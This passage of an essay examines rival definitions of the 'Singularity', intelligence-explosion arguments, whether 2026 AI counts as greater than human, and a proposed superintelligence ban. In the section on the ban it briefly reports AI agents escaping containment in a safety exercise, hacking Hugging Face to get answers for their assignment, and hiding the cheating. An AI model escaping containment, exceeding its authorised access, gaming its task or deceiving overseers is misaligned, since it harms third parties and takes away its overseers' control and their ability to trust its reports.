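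The programmer Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, replied that computers might supply too little of the world's thinking to have a visible effect yet, but that in a few decades they would supply most of it. Hanson answered that even then, at the rate of growth when he wrote, the world's computing power would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. If the economy kept pace, it would grow by about 41% a year. That would be slow compared with a change that takes weeks, but it would count as a Singularity for Christiano, who thought growth of 10% or 100% a year would be enough for most people.

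Thorstad makes much the same case as Hanson with newer evidence. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays just as slow, the whole process is only ten times faster.

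He adds that huge increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while ratings for chess and Go programs rose roughly in a straight line. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore improving its odds exponentially.

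Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he grants that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His position is compatible with a machine becoming slightly more intelligent than the cleverest human. If that happened and his arguments held, there would be a Singularity under the threshold definition but no intelligence explosion.

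Researchers at the think tank Forethought are more optimistic about growth. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that AI could speed up its own development by writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. They expect AI to take over these jobs in that order, which leads to three kinds of explosion. Each kind includes the work of the ones above it in this table.

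| Kind of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Research on computer chips | Many months, to print new chips | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | Building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | About 90% | About 10²³ times |

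*Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. The last gain assumes all the energy comes from Earth. The authors call their numbers very rough, and the probabilities they give don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Their test for acceleration is close to Hanson's. Progress speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, they estimate about 1.2 doublings of the result for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For Hanson's engineer, 1.2 would mean each 1% improvement is roughly 0.8% harder than the last, which is just easy enough for an explosion. At 0.4, each would be 2.5% harder, and progress would slow down. So the disagreement with Thorstad is over whether this figure is above or below 1, and nobody knows it very precisely.

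An intelligence explosion could happen without immediately transforming everyone's life. A software explosion could take place in existing data centres within months, while farms and hospitals carried on as before. In a full-stack explosion, robots would have to open mines and build factories and power stations, so the public could hardly miss it. Davidson and colleagues think it fairly plausible that significantly superhuman AI will come only after such an industrial expansion. In that case, much of the visible transformation might come before superintelligence, the opposite of the order Goertzel and Yudkowsky had expected.

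Even so, the threshold might come at the start of this scenario, because its AIs can already do the work of AI researchers, chip designers and construction crews, which no single human can. Under the threshold definition, someone could date the Singularity to the arrival of those AIs, years before the factories were finished.

### Signs to look for

Vinge suggested in 1998 watching for symptoms of an approaching Singularity. One was that large computer systems would become less like engineering and more like biology, so that animal terms might describe them best. Modern AI fits this fairly well, because companies train neural networks on data and cannot fully explain the results. Another symptom was that the most effective research organisations would no longer have a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers.

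He also mentioned lasting unemployment caused by technology, as opposed to jobs moving from one industry to another. But no one could tell from hiring or unemployment figures whether a machine had become more intelligent than a person. Machines of ordinary ability could end a shortage of engineers, or put people out of work for good, if they were cheap and numerous enough.

Recent language models provide some evidence about the speed of the change. Bostrom later defined a "fast takeoff" as a move from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. In March 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that the latest language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of that earlier discussion, and that no superintelligence had followed. They thought a fast takeoff very unlikely, partly because training a new model took about three months. Someone who still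 expected one could reply that those models were not yet human-level at designing better AI, which is the ability that matters for a takeoff.

Steady progress is harder to interpret. If improvements keep getting harder, as Hanson and Thorstad argue, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep up its pace, as chip makers needed more and more researchers. A steady pace would then show that AI's help had offset the difficulty, but not how much slower progress would have been without that help.

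Economic figures would probably change later still. Finney doubted that growth was the right measure, because new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put to use, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. If he was right, a mind that produced better ideas might at first only add to the backlog of unused ones.

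No productivity figure could show that Yudkowsky defined "Singularity" wrongly. If he was stipulating a meaning, there was nothing for the figure to refute. If he was reporting one, the relevant evidence is how people use the word, which might include how they react to the figure. Among people who accept that a superhuman AI exists and see ordinary growth, those who say the Singularity has not happened yet are using an outcome definition, while those who say it has happened and was duller than expected are using the threshold definition.

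Such figures can show whether the choice between the definitions has begun to matter, but only if we also make an assumption about whether the best AI systems count as greater than human. Suppose growth stays ordinary while AI improves. If the best systems do count, the world has crossed the threshold and the transformation has not yet followed. If they don't, we can learn little from ordinary growth about what a greater-than-human mind would do.

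A longer wait would be more informative, because the rival theories make similar predictions about the early years. In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have built many more factories. If Thorstad is right, it never becomes that fast. A few years of very steep growth would not settle the matter either, because such growth can stop. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model which implied that world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing hyperbolically.

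## What counts as greater than human?

Whether the best AI of 2026 is already greater than human depends on what it has to exceed, which Yudkowsky's definition leaves mostly open. He included any greater-than-human intelligence, "big or small", but did not specify which humans it must outperform, at how many things, or whether thinking faster is enough. He did exclude groups of people, and Westrup objected to that within a day.

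### Greater than whom?

The average person is a poor standard because about half of humanity already exceeds it. Each of those people would count as a greater-than-human intelligence, and a Singularity defined as the first such intelligence would have happened before the invention of writing.

Molloy took Yudkowsky to mean an AI that exceeds the "smartest humans". That must be closer to what Yudkowsky meant, but it is still ambiguous about whether the AI must exceed them overall or in every field. A machine could be the best all-round thinker in the world and still be worse at chemistry than the best chemists and worse at law than the best lawyers. Similarly, the world's best decathlete has the highest total over ten events but would lose to a specialist in nearly every one of them.

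Suppose s_f(M) is how well a machine M performs in field f, s_f(p) is how well a person p performs, and w_f is the weight of that field. The machine is the best all-rounder if, for every person p,

Σ w_f s_f(M) > Σ w_f s_f(p),

where the sums run over all fields. It beats every specialist if s_f(M) > s_f(p) for every person and every field. A machine that beats every specialist is also the best all-rounder, but the reverse need not hold. The all-round standard also requires someone to choose the weights. Athletics officials publish tables that convert a long jump and a 1,500-metre time into points, but nobody has agreed on such tables for minds.

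Surpassing humanity working together is an even higher standard, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to depend on it. His machine only has to surpass any one person, but people design machines in companies and laboratories, so a machine cleverer than any engineer might still be a worse designer than ten thousand engineers working together. Its owners could run ten thousand copies of it, but then the greater-than-human designer might be the team of copies rather than any single machine.

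In the autumn of 2026, AI proved two mathematical results that bear on this standard. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checkable proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

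On both problems, AI succeeded where the whole mathematical profession had not. That doesn't make it better at mathematics than the whole profession, since only a few mathematicians work seriously on any one problem. AI may also have had more human help than the headline suggests. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

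On 20 November Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. They had a great deal of help from AI, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). "Humanity working together" therefore now includes the use of AI, and a fair test would compare AI with mathematicians working without it.

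### In how many fields?

Surpassing humans in one field is not enough to count as greater-than-human intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2001 Yudkowsky still thought the Singularity lay ahead. Requiring a machine to surpass humans in every field is too strict, because a machine could run the world's science and still not qualify if a human were better at comedy.

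Requiring a machine to lead humans in most fields is a compromise whose result depends on how you count the fields. Suppose there are ten fields and a machine leads in four of them, including mathematics, which is 40%. If you split mathematics into algebra, geometry, analysis and number theory, a machine with the same abilities leads in seven fields out of 13, or 54%.

AI's lead over people in 2026 varied widely between fields. In theoretical physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. All the problems were well defined, so the test did not measure the ability to choose a problem worth solving, which is also part of a physicist's work.

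In summer 2026, the best bots were about as good at forecasting as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small that spring, but 20 points a year earlier.

Software engineering is harder to judge. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures the AI's independence more than its skill. Excellent human engineers also have their work reviewed and redirected by colleagues, so the figure would be more informative alongside the same one for people. Even so, the lab still needed people for most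 changes despite its strong incentive to automate.

### Is more speed enough?

A copied human brain that ran 1% faster than the original would be a very mild case of Vinge's weak superhumanity. If speed counts, the phrase "big or small" covers it. The Singularity Institute may have counted it, since its list of routes included running a scanned brain on a computer. Unless someone improved the copy, it would otherwise think much as the original did.

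A good practical reason to count speed is that people have limited time. If a proof would take a mathematician three hundred years, she will never finish it, but a copy of her running a thousand times faster would need less than four months. But the copy would only have ideas that she would have had herself, given enough time. A fast copy of an average mathematician might publish more than the best mathematician in the world and still never have the best one's ideas.

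We can separate speed from quality by asking what people could do with unlimited time. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem in TheoPhysEval. Astra solved them for under $3 each on average, so apart from the errors it exposed, its advantage there was mostly lower cost.

The Navier–Stokes proof could also be largely a result of the amount of work put in. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, about what 440 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each. This comparison is rough, because an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a mathematician does. But a government could pay a few hundred people to work on a problem for a year. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is better evidence of quality, because mathematicians had nearly fifty years to find one and did not.

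### Do groups count?

Vinge, from whom Yudkowsky took the word, clearly thought that groups could count. One of his four routes was a computer network that wakes up together with its users, and his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) has something similar. In September 1998 Hal Finney told the Extropians list that he had first met the idea of the Singularity in that novel. Its characters were in stasis when the Singularity happened and came out to an Earth with no people on it. AI does not seem to have been the cause. As far as the character who lived closest to the event could tell, people had gained something like telepathy and were joining into one mind far more powerful than any member.

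Yudkowsky answered "True" and named other Vinge stories about people who enhance their own intelligence. He expected AI to come first in real life, but only because it would be quicker. An AI can improve itself in one step, while enhanced people have to invent a better technique and then apply it to people, and he thought the surgery he had in mind would have to begin in infancy to be fully effective. He did not object that a group mind wouldn't count as a Singularity, but by July 2001 he was excluding "humans put together in interesting shapes" by definition.

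Yudkowsky had a clear reason to exclude firms and states. If Boeing counted as a greater-than-human intelligence because it can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone, then the Egyptian state that built the pyramids would count too. The Singularity would have begun long before 2001, without an institute to bring it about. But wanting to avoid this conclusion does not by itself justify the exclusion. Yudkowsky needed some difference between a firm and a superhuman mind, and he offered the words "genuine" and "hardware".

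The word "genuine" doesn't help, because anyone can call an unwelcome candidate not genuine. The word "hardware" is much more useful, because reorganising a firm doesn't change its employees' brains. A rule based on hardware therefore separates firms from AIs without mentioning either.

The rule works less well for Westrup's hive mind. If people joined it through brain implants, they would have new hardware but would also be humans in an interesting shape. Yudkowsky's exact words were "not just humans put together", and the word "just" may mean that he excludes only groups without new hardware, such as a close-knit commune. On that reading, a hive mind linked by implants would count, as would Vinge's telepaths if their powers came from new machinery in their heads.

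Vinge's network of computers and users is harder still to classify, because the new hardware lies between the people. Their brains are unchanged, as are those of a company's staff when they use telephones. The important difference is probably how much information the links carry. We count the two halves of a human brain as one mind when they exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres, but we count two colleagues who exchange a few words a second as two minds. A network could fall anywhere in between. The hardware rule is therefore principled for clear cases such as a firm or an AI, but someone has to decide where to draw the line for a closely linked network.

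Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also excluded companies and the scientific community, although he allowed "an ensemble of networked computers". He excluded them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A spokesperson could talk for it, but only with the knowledge of one scientist. The example suggests a better rule than Yudkowsky's, which is that a group counts as one mind if it can bring everything it knows to any task about as fast as a person could. Present-day firms would not meet this standard, but a hive mind might, whatever hardware it ran on.

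AI teams make this a practical question. If none of OpenAI's 10,000 agents could have found the Navier–Stokes proof alone, then only the team was greater than human. Yudkowsky excluded groups of humans, however they are organized, but did not mention groups of machines. He could reply that the agents at least run on new hardware. But anyone who excludes Boeing because none of its engineers is greater than human should hesitate to include a team of agents when none of them is either.

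### Moving the threshold to superintelligence

Bostrom's rule about companies comes from his definition of a superintelligence as a mind "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields, as well as creative work in science. He was not defining the Singularity, but one could raise Yudkowsky's threshold to this level.

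This definition would settle several of the disputes above. It compares machines with the best people rather than the average, and it excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The wide margin also makes the threshold easier to recognise. Professional forecasters were clearly better than the bots when they led by 20 points, but a lead of 0.26 points could be luck. A machine that was much better than everyone would also be more likely to transform the world than one that was slightly better, so the definition would come closer to explaining why people care about the event.

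The drawback is that the event would come later, perhaps too late for the definition to be useful. A machine slightly better than the best engineers could speed up AI research without any social skills. If Davidson and colleagues are right that superintelligence may arrive only after a huge industrial expansion, most of the transformation could happen before the Singularity. A machine that stops improving slightly above the human level would never count, although the phrase "big or small" was meant to include such minds.

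"Much" and "practically every" are not exact either, and nobody has a test for general wisdom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead described a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". He left out "the best human brains", so it is again unclear which humans he means.

### Has AI crossed the threshold?

The table applies these readings to the AI of late 2026.

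| Reading of "greater than human" | Crossed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person at most intellectual tasks | Very probably | Few people could even attempt the physics problems or the proofs |
| Better than the best person in one field | Yes | Chess since 1997; now several open problems in mathematics |
| Best all-round thinker | Depends on the weights | Very strong in mathematics and physics, level in forecasting, still steered in software |
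| Better than the best person in every field | Not shown | People still steer or contribute to about 88% of DeepMind's code changes |
| Better than all of humanity at particular problems | Yes, subject to the dispute over credit | Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP |
| Better than humanity working together at everything | No | The forecasting tie was with a team of only ten people |
| Faster or cheaper at work that experts can also do | Yes, if the problem is well defined | Under $3 for up to a day of an expert's work |
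| Greater than human as a single mind, not a team | Unclear | 10,000 agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Much better than the best people in practically every field | No | A tie in forecasting is not a wide margin |

Yudkowsky probably had the all-round thinker in mind, since his comparison between humans and chimpanzees was about intelligence in general. On that reading, someone who gives most weight to mathematics could date the Singularity to the autumn of 2026, while someone who gives most weight to running a project without supervision would say it has not happened. The threshold definition was supposed to let observers identify the Singularity without waiting for its effects, but they can do that only if they first agree on how much weight to give each ability.

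### A threshold written into law

A vague threshold is a bigger problem in criminal law than in a mailing list discussion. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

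The Act needs its own definition because people use the term "superintelligence" loosely. That same week, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill counts a system as an artificial superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

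Both definitions are based on a system's abilities, not its effects. Even the one about disempowerment requires only that a system could disempower humanity, so Lem's Honest Annie might well be illegal although she leaves people alone. Legislators have a good reason to prefer a threshold based on ability, because people could not enforce a ban that applied only after a system had disempowered them.

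However, the definitions do not quite fit the sponsors' stated purpose. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, said the aim was to stop people from building "machines humans cannot control". A machine that beat people in most domains but remained under control would still be illegal.

The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader than the bill Stan describes. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. If matching is enough, the bots' tie in forecasting meets the standard in that domain. By the day of the bill's introduction, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, was also reporting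 that a system had to exceed human ability.

None of these accounts makes clear which humans a system has to exceed. The best models of 2026 are probably already illegal if the comparison is with the average person, but probably not if it is with the best person in each domain. "Most domains" also leaves room for legal disputes over how to count domains, such as how many mathematics contains.

The ban applies only to AI, so it would allow a genetically enhanced genius, whose arrival Yudkowsky would have counted as the Singularity. It may also be unclear whether a team of agents counts as one system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to an attack on the company Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the firm to find answers for their assignment.

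The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI has a threshold based on training computation rather than on ability or effect. Stan reports that the pause covers systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. Bostrom's rough estimates for the human brain ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations is about 3 to 3,200 years of one brain's activity. The number is a very weak guide to how intelligent the system will be, but a developer can calculate it before training starts.

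The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. This is the part of the bill most likely to affect existing AI. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call, others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. A system could have some of these traits while falling far short of greater-than-human intelligence, since even children can deceive people.

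Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies are already developing. It cites the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. Reason also cites an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue over whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating, but the word "automate" has no such qualification.

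The sponsors could reply that automating research means doing all of it, and DeepMind's 88% suggests that AI does not yet do all of it. That reply would not apply to deception. Axios reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating, so at least one existing system seems to be deceptive.

Neither sponsor appears to have answered the objection directly. Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that statement does not address the ban on precursor traits. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) raises a different objection. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but thinks a permanent ban goes too far.

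In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

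## Which meaning came first, and how the word was used after 2001

In July 2001, Newstrom and Yudkowsky both argued from the history of the word "Singularity" because nobody had the power to fix its meaning, the way members of Congress can fix the legal meaning of "superintelligence" by defining it in a bill.

### Two histories of the word

Newstrom recalled that "Singularity" was a general word for growth that ends at a point nobody can see past, before people narrowed it to AI. In that broader sense, even strange matter destroying the universe would have counted.

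Less than two hours later, Yudkowsky replied by reposting his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, titled "The True Name of the Singularity". In it he described how the word had gone full circle:

1. In mathematics, a singularity was a point where a function goes to infinity.
2. Physicists used the word for the centre of a black hole, where gravity becomes infinite and the known laws stop working.
3. Vinge took the failure of the laws from this picture and left out the infinity. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from the collection *True Names and Other Dangers* in which Vinge recalls extrapolating technology and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". Vinge wrote there that creating intelligences greater than our own would bring history to a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".
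4. Futurists put the infinity back.

The fourth step began when people tried to calculate a date. The best-known calculation compared Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's processing power and gave 2035. Others looked for the year when engineers would work with individual atoms, or when lifespans would grow by more than a year per year. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky and others speculated that AI research done by AIs might run to infinity. People then merged the two ideas and applied "Singularity" to any graph that goes to infinity. Yudkowsky's example was world population, which he said fitted a curve that becomes infinite in 2029. People easily confused this use of the word with Vinge's idea, although it has nothing to do with smarter minds.

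If this history is right, Newstrom remembered a real meaning, though not the first one. Yudkowsky had also done more to spread it than the letter suggests. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 article "Staring at the Singularity", which had already called that speculation about AI research the "Singularity". Chalmers found the word on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he thought the convergence of all human history on a single point was crucial to it. Newstrom could have got the same impression from the same website.

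Sandberg jokingly replied that Newstrom must come from a parallel universe where Vinge was mainly interested in intelligence amplification. In our universe, Sandberg said, people mainly discussed "wildly evolving AI" and credited the idea to Jeremy Rifkin, a well-known critic of biotechnology. Through the joke, Sandberg was agreeing that the list had narrowed Vinge's idea to AI.

### What Vinge said he meant

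Yudkowsky was right that Vinge did not mean anything infinite. In his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators, Vinge wrote that the name's greatest weakness was probably that it implied something going infinite, which he "certainly did not mean". He regarded even very rapid change as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He rather liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, although he worried that it sounded religious.

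Newstrom's memory of a wall was more accurate. Vinge told Broderick that he had used the word for "a place where a model of physical reality fails". He had also liked that things in or near many of general relativity's singularities are unknowable. In 1998 he confirmed that a prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but increasingly found a more moderate view plausible. Vinge's account counts against Yudkowsky's definition of 28 July 2001, which left out prediction, and supports the letter, which included it.

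Newstrom was also right that the word did not originally mean AI, since AI was only one of Vinge's four routes. But all four lead to superhuman intelligence, so strange matter would not qualify. Vinge told Broderick that his concept was "really quite limited". In 1998 he wrote that he used the word for one particular form of progress "and the consequences of that progress".

None of this settles whether the Singularity is the superhuman mind or what follows from it. Vinge's 1993 essay calls both superhumanity and the intellectual runaway its "essence", but some less famous sentences support the second meaning. Near the beginning, Vinge predicts a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth and calls the creation of greater-than-human entities "the precise cause of this change". Later, he expects the Singularity to arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution because it involves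 a runaway, and adds that "the precipitating event" may surprise even the researchers responsible.

If making the mind precipitates the Singularity, the two are not the same event. Vinge may not have chosen his words that carefully, but together with the 1998 replies they suggest that he meant both superhuman intelligence and its consequences. The threshold definition includes only the superhuman intelligence, and Newstrom's includes only one of the consequences.

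### What being first can prove

Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the first use of the word in futurism, but Vinge himself had quoted an earlier remark by von Neumann about accelerating technology. If the earliest use decided the meaning, that remark would favour a definition based on the pace of technological change.

Transpolitica quotes a still earlier use by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" where a tiny cause decides a large outcome and prediction becomes impossible. His examples include the spark that sets fire to a forest and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Maxwell's use would favour the prediction view if "singular point" counts as the same term and his examples count as the same subject as the technological Singularity.

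Yudkowsky could answer that the origin of the present use is what matters, and that people on the list got the word from Vinge. This is a good reason to credit Vinge, and it allows us to correct anyone who says he predicted infinite growth. But it does not show what people meant by the word in 2001, because a word's meaning can change after someone coins it. Yudkowsky himself did not treat earlier usage as binding, since he had deliberately given "Singularitarian" a new meaning the year before.

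The same argument came up again in 2013. Michael Anissimov, a futurist who had worked for the Singularity Institute, wanted people to stick to the "original documents". In *Singularity Defined and Refined*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2013) replied that meanings change. "Awful" once meant full of awe, and "egregious" was once a compliment for someone who stood out from the flock.

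These examples show that later speakers don't have to keep a word's first meaning, but they don't show that every new meaning is a good one. The blogger proposed defining the Singularity as limitless intelligence that creates utopia, which would rule out disaster by definition. The blogger also complained that Singularity University, a California organisation that teaches about new technology, used the word for "dramatic technological change". Under that definition, people could suppose that the iPhone was the Singularity.

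As that complaint suggests, a word that covers both a telephone and a superhuman mind is not much use, and readers of Vinge need to know what he was writing about. These are better reasons to keep an old meaning than its age. But a new definition could be just as precise if its users explained it. Anissimov's rule would not have ended the dispute, because Vinge's essay can be read in more than one way.

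### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007, Yudkowsky had stopped defending one meaning of "Singularity" and divided discussion of it into three schools, giving each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
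| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter ones | The process races to superintelligence before it reaches physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky |

He thought the core claims supported each other but the strong claims tended to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that is impossible if the strong Event Horizon claim is true. They are also assuming a steady pace, whereas the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies a much faster one. Those two claims also conflict, because a rapid rise to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

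Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.99, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 improvements in total, including itself, before the process dies out. If the average is 1.01, the process keeps growing, and the thousandth round alone contains about 21,000 improvements.

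The threshold definition is not one of the three schools. Yudkowsky now wrote that the original meaning of "Singularity" was Vinge's Event Horizon thesis, a claim about what superhuman minds would do to the future. He also mocked a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he blamed on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. In that version, some nerds believe that an unspecified "huge nerd thing" will happen.

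Yudkowsky also rejected a definition from the old Extropian FAQ, in which the Singularity is the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, a question one could also ask about his own 2001 definition.

His three schools became a standard way to introduce the subject. Chalmers recommended them in a footnote, and the *FAI FAQ draft*, written for newcomers to friendly AI, used them to explain the word. But there were more than three meanings in circulation. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010), Sandberg, by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine. Besides Yudkowsky's three, they were:

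- technology that helps people develop better technology faster
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the Extropian FAQ's point of fastest growth
- infinite progress in a finite time.

The threshold definition is the second on this list. Sandberg credited it to the Singularity Institute and quoted its wording, which required only "smarter-than-human intelligence", although his heading was "superintelligence". He listed Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, under the intelligence explosion instead. He listed Vinge under the prediction horizon but noted that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several senses. Infinite progress is the closest match to Newstrom's memory, but Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, found it plausible.

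Sandberg's simplest model shows why the threshold needs its own entry. If human intelligence stays at X and machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, where t is time, the machine overtakes people at t = (X − a)/b even though its growth rate stays constant.

Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at zero and rises one point a year, while people range from 95 to 105. The machine is less intelligent than everyone for 95 years, then passes all of humanity in the next ten. If people mostly notice differences near their own level, this will look like a sudden leap. Under the threshold definition, the Singularity happens when the machine passes 105. It never happens under the definitions that require accelerating change or an intelligence explosion, because the machine improves at a constant rate.

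### Chalmers begins where the threshold ends

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguished three senses of the word. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The third, moderate sense is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the "core sense" and said he would use the word only in this sense.

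He needed three levels of machine intelligence to set out the argument:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He argued that AI will exist before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and each "soon after" to mean within decades. He also assumed that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

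For an artificial mind, the threshold definition puts the Singularity at the arrival of AI+. Chalmers's Singularity is the rise from AI+ to AI++, which the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) describes as "the rapid transition from greater-than-human artificial intelligence to superintelligence". On his timetable, AI+ could arrive decades before that rise is complete. If AI+ arrived and never improved further, the Singularity would have happened by Yudkowsky's 2001 definition but not by Chalmers's.

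Chalmers drew this conclusion in his reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, including ones by Goertzel, Hanson, Broderick and Kurzweil. He wrote that most of the science fiction Broderick had discussed was about greater-than-human intelligence, an important topic that "falls short of a full singularity". Goertzel had rejected the threshold in 2001 because a superhuman mind might not transform the world. Chalmers had a different objection, since his Singularity depends only on how intelligent minds become.

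### Researchers choose other words

The Singularity Institute gave up its name in January 2013, a month after Singularity University bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI (2013), the institute agreed to the change so that people would not confuse the two organisations. The change did not come from a disagreement about the word. The institute chose a general name after researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded too narrow or "partisan". It kept its mission of making sure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", so its subject was still the threshold, though it no longer called this the Singularity.

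Many researchers did the same. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to beginners, reports that people used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community no longer uses it much. The EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* page mentions "technological singularity" only as another name for its topic.

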